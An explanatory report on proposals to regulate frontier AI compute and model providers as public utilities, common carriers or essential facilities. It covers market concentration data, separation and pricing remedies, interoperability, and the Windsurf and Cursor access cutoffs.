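# Public utility, common carrier and essential facilities regulation for frontier AI

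## The three legal tools and the bottlenecks they assume

Public utility regulation, common carriage and the essential facilities doctrine limit a private firm's freedom to choose its customers and its terms. Legislatures and courts developed them largely for railways, telephone networks and power companies, whose customers needed the service and could rarely buy it elsewhere. Since 2023, some legal scholars and policy groups, most of them American, have proposed applying the same law to companies that rent out compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models) and companies that sell access to frontier models. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses, and frontier models are the most capable of these. Outside developers mostly use frontier models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests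 to a model and pay for the answers.

The fullest early proposal was *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). Like the work that followed, it assumes that a few firms control bottlenecks that everyone else in AI has to pass through. Critics dispute this factual premise at least as much as they dispute the law.

Utility regulation sets rules in advance for firms that supply essential services where competition is weak. A legislature passes a statute, and an agency usually applies it. The agency may approve prices, set quality standards, require the firm to extend its service to new places, or keep it out of neighbouring lines of business. These duties apply because of the kind of business the firm is in, so nobody has to prove that it has misbehaved.

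A common carrier is a business that must serve all comers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination. English and American judges imposed this duty on ferries and carriers of goods long before legislatures wrote it into railway and telephone statutes. It is less demanding than full utility regulation, since a carrier can often set its own prices as long as they are reasonable and it treats similar customers alike. In practice the two overlap, and regulated railways were usually subject to both. Applied to AI, this duty would stop a model company from turning away an application developer merely because the developer had become a competitor.

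The essential facilities doctrine is part of antitrust, the law against monopolisation and restraints on competition. An essential facility is an input that a monopolist controls and that rivals need but cannot feasibly duplicate. A rival refused access can sue, and if the facts meet the court's conditions (American judges commonly use a four-part test), the judge can order the monopolist to grant access.

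| Tool | Who imposes the duty | When | On whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility regulation | A legislature by statute, then an agency by rule or order | Before any harm | Every firm in the category |
| Common carriage | Courts under the common law, or a legislature or agency | The duty stands in advance; a refused customer can complain | Every business that offers such a service to the public |
| Essential facilities | A court, in a lawsuit | After a refusal | The monopolist in the case |

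The timing of regulation matters in a fast-moving industry. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules made in advance because antitrust cases take years, settle one dispute at a time, and depend on doctrines that American courts have narrowed over four decades. They accept that such rules can do harm, such as by raising barriers to entry, and recommend them only where the benefits outweigh that risk. Abbott and Marar, of the free-market Mercatus Center, disagree in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* They regard existing antitrust law as adequate and flexible, and expect early intervention to burden firms over harms that have not appeared.

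### What makes a business a utility

Governments have treated a surprisingly mixed group of businesses as public utilities. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, lists railways, airlines, pipelines, the telegraph and banking, but also wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. He and his colleagues call the field the law of networks, platforms and utilities. Its members tend to share these features:

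- They are inputs into many other activities, often essential ones, and so resemble infrastructure.
- They sell services rather than goods. Customers cannot trade the service among themselves, which gives the provider power over them.
- Something weakens competition. It may be that one or a few firms can efficiently serve the whole demand, or that the service gains value as more people join it (a network effect). A firm may also be the only practical choice for some users, for example because switching is costly, or firms in the same layer may have to connect to one another, as postal services do.

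Sitaraman writes that lawmakers reasoned by analogy, never from a checklist, when they chose which businesses to regulate. The businesses they picked have something closer to a family resemblance than a fixed set of shared traits.

Access to a model through an API seems to fit the category, because it is a service, it feeds into other firms' products, and the buyer can't resell it. A chip is a harder case because it is a good that the buyer owns and can resell. Roughly the same problem arises with an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. An analogical test can still include both despite these mismatches. But that flexibility means a company can't easily tell in advance whether it is covered, and a determined advocate can find a resemblance almost anywhere. Weak competition is the part of Sitaraman's list that evidence can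 test, and testing it requires knowing where in the industry to look.

### The AI stack

The AI industry is usually described as a supply chain, called the AI stack, with four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A question typed into ChatGPT uses all four. In Narechania and Sitaraman's account, the application passes the question to an OpenAI model, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

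Concentration is greatest at the bottom of the AI stack, in chips. Press reports that the two professors collected in 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at between 80 and 95%. Only Samsung could make chips comparable to TSMC's, and only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines that print the smallest circuits. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) still described Nvidia as dominant in design and TSMC in fabrication. One layer up, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market, according to Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*.

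Narechania and Sitaraman divide the model layer into data, the models trained on that data, and the APIs and download hubs through which developers reach those models. Most new companies start in the top layer, applications.

Most of the large firms operate in more than one layer. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out cloud capacity, offer models and own major applications. Large firms have also invested in the supposed challengers. Microsoft and Nvidia have put billions into OpenAI, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have put billions into Anthropic. So a start-up may buy its model from a company that sells a rival product, and that company may depend for compute on an investor that has its own model.

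### The natural monopoly test

High market shares can come from a good product or from luck. The stronger claim is that the economics of the industry push it towards a single supplier. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. If C(q) is the cost of producing q units, the condition is

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms.

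If a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per unit to serve, one firm supplying 1 billion units spends $2 billion. Two firms splitting that demand must each train a model, so together they spend $3 billion, or 50% more. At 20 billion units, one firm spends $21 billion and two firms spend $22 billion, or about 5% more.

The inequality holds both times, so by the textbook definition both markets are natural monopolies. But the definition doesn't measure how much a second firm adds to total cost. To offset that added cost, competition would have to eliminate the serving cost entirely in the small market, but save only five cents a unit in the large one. In general, with training cost F, serving cost c per unit and output q, the second firm raises total cost by the fraction F/(F + cq). As serving costs grow relative to training costs, that fraction and the efficiency argument for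 a single supplier both shrink towards nothing.

But training costs may grow too. If the invented model cost $10 billion to train, two firms would spend a third more than one even at 20 billion units. Actual spending suggests that training is still a large expense. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the latest of the venture capital firm's yearly market reports, estimates that each dollar spent on developing models this year brings in $1.70 of revenue from businesses using AI. The formula can't use that ratio directly, because revenue includes profit margins and applications, and the development figure covers many firms duplicating each other's work. Still, the ratio is far below the 20 to 1 in the large-market example.

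But demand for serving models is rising very fast. Menlo Ventures found that on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models, traffic from agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 37-fold since February 2026 and made up 80% of all use.

A second problem with reading too much into the condition is that it assumes the firms sell the same thing, and buyers of AI don't behave as though they do. In a January 2026 survey of 100 large companies, 81% were using or testing at least three model families, with OpenAI ahead in general chatbots and Anthropic in software development (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). If a second firm makes a different product, buyers get something in return for the duplicated training cost.

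### The forecasts, and what happened

The natural monopoly argument predates ChatGPT. Narechania made it in a 2022 law review article, *Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly*, and Narechania and Sitaraman later wrote that the article had found natural monopoly characteristics "even under narrow economic definitions". Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, analysed the economics of the ChatGPT era. They argued that training is a large fixed cost, adapting a model to a customer adds a smaller one, and running it costs little, so the average cost falls as use grows. One company can also make several models more cheaply than several companies can make one each. Scarce data, compute and talent keep newcomers out, and companies that lead early gain an advantage. They expected the frontier to end up with one producer or a handful, possibly needing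 regulation like a public utility's, and models behind the frontier to face intense competition. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of the research organisation RAND examined the same question in September 2024, and Ramzanali and Rajan cite all three studies for the view that the market has features of a natural monopoly.

OpenAI was the clear leader when Vipra and Korinek wrote, but it later lost that position, at least among business customers. In *2025*, the previous Menlo report, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated how American enterprises divided their spending on model APIs. The 2026 report updates the figures. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, the firm that comes out best.

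| Share of enterprise API spending | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Sum of the three squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 2,693 |
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 |

The last column gives a minimum value for the concentration index that competition authorities use, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share and reaches 10,000 for a pure monopoly. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. This market was above that threshold in every year shown, yet the leader lost its place within two years. High concentration coexisted with real rivalry for the top spot, which makes the argument hard to settle with the index alone.

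These market shares are uncertain. Menlo's 2025 figures come from 495 American decision-makers, who reported how they split their workloads. Tully and colleagues then weighted the answers by company size and checked them against published financials. Wang and colleagues surveyed bigger companies only weeks later and got the opposite ranking, with OpenAI taking about 56% of spending, but their sample left out AI coding start-ups, which are among Anthropic's best customers. Both surveys also came from investors in the company they ranked first. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Wang and colleagues work for the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. Still, both surveys show a concentrated market, and a 56% share alone adds more than 3,100 to the index.

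Payment records are a useful check because they don't depend on what executives remember. Using data from the business-spending company Ramp, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These figures count customers, not dollars, and 1% of businesses account for 80% of what the two companies receive. Average prices per token, the small unit of text that providers charge for, fell 21% in a month. In the same month, the share of businesses paying a third competitor, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

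None of that resembles a settled monopoly, but Kharazian credits SpaceXAI with an immense advantage in compute. If the firms that break into the market are the ones that already have compute, the bottleneck may be compute rather than the models.

Abbott and Marar base the optimists' case on the number of capable labs, noting that by November 2024 seventeen had produced models better than GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had been far ahead in September 2023. They also argue that data is an ordinary cost of doing business and does not keep newcomers out, since they can license it, buy it or collect it from the web. Their evidence on data is fairly persuasive, but it does not address compute. Vipra and Korinek expected labs behind the frontier to catch up in the way these seventeen did when they overtook a model from early 2023. Abbott and Marar's own figures also show that ChatGPT still had 61.3%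 of the consumer chatbot market in December 2025.

### Serial monopoly

Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a provider can have a monopolist's power for as long as it leads, even if that is only for the months after a major release. They call this a "serial monopoly". The threat of being overtaken within two years may therefore not be enough to keep leaders honest. Ramzanali and Rajan think a serial monopoly could be more dangerous to application developers than an ordinary one, because a short advantage can turn into lasting control when the technology is moving quickly. They add that the turnover at the top might stop if models become better than people at improving models.

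How much this matters depends on how quickly customers can leave. A start-up whose product relies on one model can fail before a rival lab catches up. Ramzanali and Rajan have in mind Anthropic's 2025 decision to cut off the coding company Windsurf. The large firms in the a16z survey are better protected because most already use several families of models, but Wang and colleagues also report that switching costs are rising.

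Menlo's figures support the argument better than the "serial" label, because they show only one change of leader, followed by a lead that widened from 13 percentage points to 24. If the trend continues, the worry will be plain monopoly, but the serial version becomes more plausible if SpaceXAI or another company reverses it. This difference matters for the choice of legal tool. An antitrust case takes years and binds one defendant, who may no longer be the leader when judgment comes, whereas a rule for every provider above some size would also apply to the next leader.

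### Do open-weight models solve the problem?

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so a developer who has one cannot be cut off by its maker. Narechania and Sitaraman gave four reasons in 2024 for doubting that this would cure concentration:

- Openness comes in degrees, and some licences forbid using a model to compete with its owner.
- Open models do nothing about concentration in chips and cloud computing.
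- Because they depend on those layers, the integrated giants can squeeze them, by favouring their own models or by copying. Amazon, for example, built a database service on the open-source MongoDB and sold it in competition with MongoDB.
- Dominant firms use openness to entrench themselves, as Google did with the Android phone system.

For a while, events seemed to support them. Tully and colleagues estimate that the open-weight share of American enterprise use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, as Meta's Llama models stagnated. Chinese models accounted for about 1% of all use. The open-weight share then returned to 19%, and the growth came from Chinese models. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's 2026 survey, puts Chinese developers' share of American companies' spending on open models at 89%. Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 61% alone,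 and Llama has fallen to 7%.

Narechania and Sitaraman warned in 2024 that open models might never gain a foothold against integrated rivals. Open models' one-fifth share of enterprise use counts against that part of their argument. The successful open models also come from outside the American cloud giants, so they are not a tool of those companies in the way Android was a tool of Google.

Open models account for only 4% of spending, though, down from 6% a year earlier, because they are so cheap. 岳 reports an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models. Buyers are evidently willing to pay more than five times as much for the closed ones, so the cheap alternative limits what anyone can charge for routine work but does little to hold down prices at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek's split between a concentrated frontier and a competitive market behind it describes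 this fairly well.

The alternative is also politically fragile. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' reliance on Chinese models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A wider ban would remove most of the open-weight competition that American buyers now use. Whatever Congress does, buyers will still depend on the lower layers, because a company that downloads Kimi for free needs chips to run it, and most companies rent those from a cloud provider.

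## Regulating compute and models as utilities

Since most AI companies have to rent compute, Narechania and Sitaraman aim their strongest remedy at the cloud layer. They start from the harms they expect if a few firms control the AI stack without regulation, the plainest of which is high prices. Amazon's cloud business could earn margins of about 30%, they report, and a16z estimated that the fifty leading public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own servers. Companies tend to stay with their cloud provider anyway, because moving is expensive and technically difficult.

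Favouritism matters most when supplies are short. During the 2021 chip shortage, TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of those for several other kinds of chip. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites evidence from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers. One cloud company had moved a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. Cloud companies also gave better prices to business partners, especially the AI companies they had invested in.

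Narechania and Sitaraman expect the harm to reach beyond the companies that buy compute. A flaw in a dominant model would spread to every application built on it, and an attack on one cloud provider could stop many services at once. They also expect concentrated wealth to turn into political influence. Their evidence is strongest for chips and cloud computing. Much of their case about models was, in 2024, a forecast drawn from railways and computer operating systems.

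Sitaraman returned to the subject in October 2026, asking which layers need regulation and which tools suit each one. He stressed that utility law never applied a single blueprint to every industry. The 2024 article had already matched tools to layers in some detail.

| Tool | Precedent | Place in the AI stack |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Hepburn Act of 1906 | Between the cloud and the layers above it |
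| Neutrality rules | Railways' and telephone companies' published prices | Chips, cloud, datasets, models and APIs |
| Price regulation | Utility rates that allow a reasonable return | An addition to neutrality rules where needed |
| Interoperability | Telephone number portability | Cloud platforms, APIs and model training |
| Public options | Municipal services that compete with private ones | Compute and data |

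### Separating the cloud from the models

Structural separation bans one firm from operating in two linked layers. The Hepburn Act barred railways from carrying goods produced by companies they had a stake in, with an exception for one commodity. A railway that owned a coal mine had a reason to charge rival mines more or leave their coal waiting for wagons, and the ban removed that incentive. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud companies from higher layers, such as model development, for the same reason. Google, for example, could not both rent compute to other model developers and develop Gemini.

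They prefer separation partly because it is easier to enforce than a rule about conduct. A regulator can enforce separation mostly by checking who owns what, while enforcing equal treatment requires it to compare prices, service quality and places in the queue, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to accuse a supplier they depend on. But an independent cloud company could still turn customers away or overcharge them, so the two professors would add neutrality rules, which require equal treatment of similar customers.

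They would let companies both design chips and provide cloud computing for now. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, and chips built for a particular task can run trained models efficiently. Forcing the cloud companies out of chip design could remove some of Nvidia's most likely challengers. But if companies can keep combining the two businesses, newcomers may eventually have to enter both at once to compete.

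American regulators faced a similar choice over cable broadband. Some advocates wanted cable companies to open their wires to rival internet providers, while others replied that the companies had to control the network to provide good service. Companies have an incentive to make that technical argument whether or not it is true. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore give a regulator the power to collect technical information, and would apply neutrality and interoperability rules in the meantime.

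Ramzanali turned the idea into sample legislation. Under his draft, cloud companies could keep the infrastructure they rent out and the platforms on which customers build software, but they would have to give up AI models, applications and finished online software that depend on them. A separated Amazon Web Services could not share staff or directors with Amazon. An agency would sort the hundreds of cloud products into categories, but the duty to separate would apply even if the agency did not act.

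Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a break-up, because some customers hesitate to buy from a cloud company whose parent competes with them. His proposal exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves, as Meta does. The exemption keeps the law manageable, since firms of all sizes run their own computers. But a cloud company determined to keep its models could qualify by no longer renting to outsiders, which would leave start-ups with less compute to choose from.

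Contracts can also undermine separation. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Ramzanali proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. His concern is financial. The same companies are selling AI software and building the data centres and chips behind it, which he thinks distorts investment and could hasten a crash. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, this separation would not limit commercial agreements. The FTC found that the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic included exclusivity rights, revenue sharing and commitments to spend. Firms with different owners can recreate a good deal of favouritism through terms like these. Separation would be easy to enforce, but by itself it would prevent less favouritism than the railway comparison suggests.

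### Setting the price of compute

Narechania and Sitaraman mention price regulation only briefly, as an addition to equal access. A duty to serve everyone means little if the provider can name a price that nobody can pay. The traditional method lets a utility recover its costs and earn a reasonable return:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital invested

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. A hypothetical data centre has $10 billion of capital, $1.2 billion of yearly operating costs and an allowed return of 8%. It uses its 300,000 chips 80% of the time, so it sells about 2.1 billion chip-hours a year. The first-year price depends heavily on how long the regulator expects the equipment to last.

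| Expected life | Depreciation | Return | Operating costs | Allowed revenue | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $2.0bn | $0.8bn | $1.2bn | $4.0bn | $1.90 |
| Three years | $3.3bn | $0.8bn | $1.2bn | $5.3bn | $2.54 |

If the regulator spreads the equipment's cost over five years and the equipment is worthless after three, $4 billion is still unpaid. Either later customers pay for useless machines or investors take the loss. If the regulator chooses three years and the equipment lasts five, early customers pay a third too much. The price then drops to about 57 cents in the fourth and fifth years because the capital is paid off.

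The example overstates the gap between the two prices a little, because buildings and power equipment outlast chips. If those longer-lived assets made up $4 billion of the capital, and the regulator assumed the same life for them in both cases, the gap would shrink by two-fifths but still be large. A regulator can misjudge the life of water mains by two years without much effect on the bill, but two years is a big part of a chip's life.

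Chips can also lose their value long before they break. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performed three times as well as its predecessor. By that estimate, an hour on the older chip is worth about a third as much to a customer as an hour on the H100. A regulated price based on what the older chip cost could soon be far above what anyone would pay.

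The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified a different problem in 1962. A regulated firm can profit from spending too much on capital if its allowed return is higher than the return investors require. Suppose investors in the data centre would accept 6%, and the company considers buying another $1 billion of equipment that would save $100 million a year in operating costs. In the first year, five-year depreciation and the investors' 6% come to $260 million, so the purchase is wasteful. But the company can collect $280 million for it under the formula. After the savings, customers pay $180 million more, and the owners keep an extra $20 million.

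The incentive disappears if the regulator sets the return exactly right, and it weakens if customers can go elsewhere. Regulators can also refuse to count wasteful purchases, although that means second-guessing engineers who know more. Telephone regulators partly switched to price caps, which fix prices for several years and let the company keep what it saves. To set a price cap on compute, regulators would have to forecast how fast chips will improve, which is much the same guess as the one about chip lifetimes.

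Ramzanali worries about excessive investment in data centres, which cost-based pricing could reward. His cloud blueprint would require providers to publish their prices and would ban the private volume discounts and free credits that make those prices hard to compare, but it contains no general price formula. Price-setting looks even less suitable for models, because a regulator that needed a year to set a rate would be working from obsolete figures if prices kept falling at the pace Kharazian found.

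### Making it easier to leave

Interoperability rules are meant to make it easier for customers to leave a provider, without regulating its prices. For example, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched provider. It also required the companies to connect their networks, so a customer of a small company could still call everyone else.

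Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API for AI models. A developer who had built a product on an OpenAI model could then send the same requests to a Google model without rewriting the code that connects to it. The popularity of OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API, suggests that the technical obstacle to switching is modest and that the market can remove some of it without regulation. But a common API can't make two models behave alike, so a developer who has spent months adjusting instructions and tests to one model would still have to revise them after switching.

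Ramzanali distinguishes leaving a cloud provider from using several at once. Leaving may take weeks or months of transferring enormous datasets and rewriting software. Cloud companies make it harder by charging "egress fees" for taking data out, though they charge no separate fee for bringing it in. He would ban these fees, although customers might still face other costs.

Using several clouds together requires systems that continually exchange data. Ramzanali gives the example of a life science company that keeps its main systems with Amazon, analyses business data with Microsoft, trains a genetics model on cheaper chips from the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and runs the finished model with Google. An agency would decide which products had to work together, based on their popularity and technical feasibility. Law can't remove every obstacle, because large datasets take time to move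 and distance causes delays.

The most ambitious suggestion is to require competitors to train a shared model through federated learning. Usually, each company trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, which combines them and sends everyone an improved version. The raw data never leaves the companies that hold it. Narechania and Sitaraman hope this would stop one firm from pulling ahead merely because it has more users to learn from. But every participant receives the improvements, including those that contributed little, so each has less reason to pay for good data. Narechania and Sitaraman also accept that the rules would have to deal with personal information.

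The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that utility regulation should focus entirely on training datasets. This duty would apply at an earlier stage than a rule about APIs, because it would affect who can build a model as well as who can use one. Narechania and Sitaraman take a more limited approach to data, proposing more public datasets and equal-access rules for commercially available data collections.

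Data is in some ways easier to share than compute, since one company's use of a dataset doesn't stop another from using it. But datasets can contain personal information and other people's creative work, so a duty to supply every developer could multiply the harm from collecting that material. Abbott and Marar's evidence on data also weakens the case for treating all of it as a bottleneck. Cohen's approach is most convincing for data that nobody else can realistically assemble.

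### Public compute

A public option is a government service that people can choose alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman want one for compute, so that researchers and smaller companies have an alternative to private providers and those providers face another competitor. Their example is a supercomputer that Japan was building for companies developing AI. They also suggest a cooperative research cloud owned jointly by universities, nonprofits and government.

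Ownership matters because buying compute from commercial clouds would help researchers but also send more money to the dominant providers. American officials proposed a National AI Research Resource to widen access to compute, but left it unclear how much of the capacity the government would run itself and how much it would buy from those clouds. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) defines "public AI" as public ownership of some layers together with utility-style regulation of the private industry.

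*After the AI Crash* suggests a cheaper way to start, in which Congress could turn data centres stranded by a crash into a public cloud. The government might get buildings and power connections at a good price. But the chips would already be ageing, so the public cloud would need regular funding to replace them. Without that funding, the cloud would soon be useful only for less demanding work and would put little pressure on prices at the frontier.

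### Does AI change too fast to regulate?

Lawmakers can take years to write a rule, and the technology may have changed by the time the rule takes effect. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the harms come from the structure of the supply chain, which changes much more slowly than the products. They add that waiting makes regulation harder to impose. Regulators know too little to act confidently early in a technology's life, but by the time they know more, the companies have become powerful enough to resist. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

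The reply is convincing for cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 66% of the market according to Ramzanali's 2025 blueprint, and 62% according to more recent figures in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The reply is less convincing for models, where the leading supplier to businesses changed within two years. The boundary between chips and cloud is also moving, because Nvidia is entering cloud computing and its cloud customers are designing chips.

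Some regulatory tools also go out of date faster than others. Price formulas and detailed technical standards depend on which chip is best this year, but a ban on owning both a cloud company and a model developer doesn't. The objection that AI changes too quickly for utility regulation is therefore a good reason to avoid some utility rules, but not to reject them all.

A financial crash could make delaying regulation more harmful. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb failing rivals, as happened after railway busts, unless regulators act first. His warning strengthens the case for preparing merger and ownership rules early, but it doesn't by itself justify regulating the price of models.

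### Innovation and the protection of incumbents

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies can launch new technology without prior approval and the law deals with harm afterwards. He argues that utility regulation suppresses experiments and protects dominant firms. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that an unregulated bottleneck can suppress more experiments than regulation does. If a cloud or model company can copy its customers' products or cut off their access, investors have less reason to fund those customers. Economists call markets that investors avoid for this reason "kill zones".

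The kill-zone argument has a sound mechanism, but the two professors support it with an economic model rather than measurements of AI investment. Investors have funded AI coding start-ups even though Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools, so competing with a supplier hasn't made start-ups impossible to finance. This doesn't rule out a kill zone, because companies that never started are hard to count.

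Telecoms history provides evidence for both sides. Narechania and Sitaraman credit the growth of internet applications to rules that separated them from the companies carrying their data and required those companies to treat them equally. Under the FCC's rules, a telephone company could not simply reserve its lines for its own online services, and outsiders could reach customers without building a network. The internet's growth had many other causes, such as public research and cheaper computers, so we can't tell from that growth how much the rules contributed.

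Similar rules also kept useful products off the market. American telephone companies had wanted to offer voicemail since around 1980, but FCC restrictions, and later the court settlement that broke up AT&T, delayed them for about a decade. In 1997 the economist Jerry Hausman estimated that by 1994 the service was worth more than $1 billion a year to consumers. Voicemail worked best inside the telephone network, so consumers lost out when the rules kept the network's owner from offering it.

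Whether separation helps therefore depends on where the best new AI products come from. It should help if they mostly come from outsiders who need access to compute and models, but it could cause losses like those Hausman found if they come from designing chips, data centres and models together. Narechania and Sitaraman recognise this risk for chips and cloud but give it less weight for cloud and models, even though they have little direct evidence that integration is unimportant there.

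Utility law's aims also lend some support to Thierer's point about incumbents. Sitaraman lists preventing "destructive competition" among them, and a regulator can easily use that aim to keep newcomers out. He acknowledges that some critics see the whole field as regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own benefit. He replies that many of the rules protect businesses from one another and encourage investment by making an essential service reliable and fairly priced.

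The design of the law can reduce the danger, but Ramzanali's blueprint is weak on this point. It sets no minimum size, so a new cloud company would face the same duties as Amazon. He argues that the market has no meaningful small-business participation and that entrants should meet the same standards. But CoreWeave was worth about one-fortieth as much as the cloud giants' parent companies in 2025, and a legal department that would be a minor expense for Amazon could be a serious one for a smaller challenger. A size threshold would keep the heaviest duties on the companies whose power prompted the proposal.

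## Requiring model providers to serve customers on equal terms

Separating cloud companies from model developers would not govern how the developers treat their own customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell API access to companies whose products compete with theirs, most visibly in software development. Ramzanali and Rajan would let developers sell both API access and competing products but impose a neutrality rule on them. Their sample statute takes its main sentence from the Communications Act of 1934, which bans unjust discrimination by telephone companies.

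### What the sample statute would require

The general rule forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. It applies to prices, including discounts and free trials, and to speed, reliability, limits on the number of requests and access to new versions of a model. A provider may not favor its subsidiaries, investors, partners or the companies it has invested in. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Under this rule, OpenAI could not give Harvey faster service than it gives Harvey's rivals.

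Ramzanali and Rajan also want the rule to cover the provider's own products, but their sample text is less clear about this because it refers to customers that the provider owns or operates. A court might not consider Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, to be a customer of Anthropic. Congress would need to cover such products explicitly, since the proposal is mainly meant to stop providers from favouring them.

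The draft then bans some practices outright. A provider could not:

- bundle a model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it;
- give affiliates priority when compute is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with it;
- make access depend on the customer accepting any of these practices.

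Providers would also have to publish their prices, their reasons for refusing service and their policies on service quality, including who gets priority.

Ramzanali and Rajan would still let providers sell faster or better service at a higher price. The statute doesn't mention price tiers, so a court would have to decide whether a particular tier was unreasonable. A fast tier open to anyone who pays is an easy case. A discount for customers who buy ten billion tokens a month is harder, because it is formally open to everyone but only a few large companies could use it.

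The draft has no size threshold, and it defines a foundation model so broadly that a small company's spam filter might qualify. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes similar duties only for providers that compete with their customers, can worsen those customers' service without changing prices, and have customers who can't switch without costly rebuilding or worse results. This narrower group is a better target, although someone would have to establish these facts for each provider before the duties applied.

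Ramzanali and Rajan describe four routes to neutrality. They prefer an act of Congress, which would bind the whole industry. The FTC could try to write a rule under its power over unfair methods of competition, but it would certainly face a lawsuit. Courts could order neutrality as a remedy in antitrust cases, one provider at a time. Companies could adopt it voluntarily, though they have little reason to without political pressure. State legislatures might act too, as California did when it passed a net neutrality law in 2018.

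### Windsurf and Cursor

The main example in *AI Neutrality* is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran on Claude by default. By April 2025 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two companies had agreed on a deal. At the start of June, before either had announced one, Anthropic told Windsurf it would withdraw access to several Claude models within about five days.

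Windsurf lost "nearly all" the capacity it bought directly from Anthropic for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition. It still had some capacity from other companies that ran Claude, and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. Ramzanali and Wheeler therefore overstated the withdrawal when they wrote, in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), that Anthropic had cut off Windsurf's ability to access Claude. But even the partial cut drove some users to competitors.

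Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said that the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Kaplan confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason and added that compute was limited. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of capacity may well first drop a customer that is about to join a rival.

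OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other staff and to license its technology, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company in July. By July 16 all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that ownership mattered more than capacity, although Anthropic was also expecting new capacity from Amazon, some of which may have arrived by then.

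In a larger case, OpenAI announced on August 28, 2026 that it would stop supplying the coding company Cursor on November 12, and that Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* justifies the cutoff by the conduct of Elon Musk's companies, saying that Twitter, after Musk bought it, broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

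The worry is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Cursor's users generate a huge number of answers that could help train Grok. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, and that developers can still use supported models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. The withdrawal also helps OpenAI's competing product, Codex.

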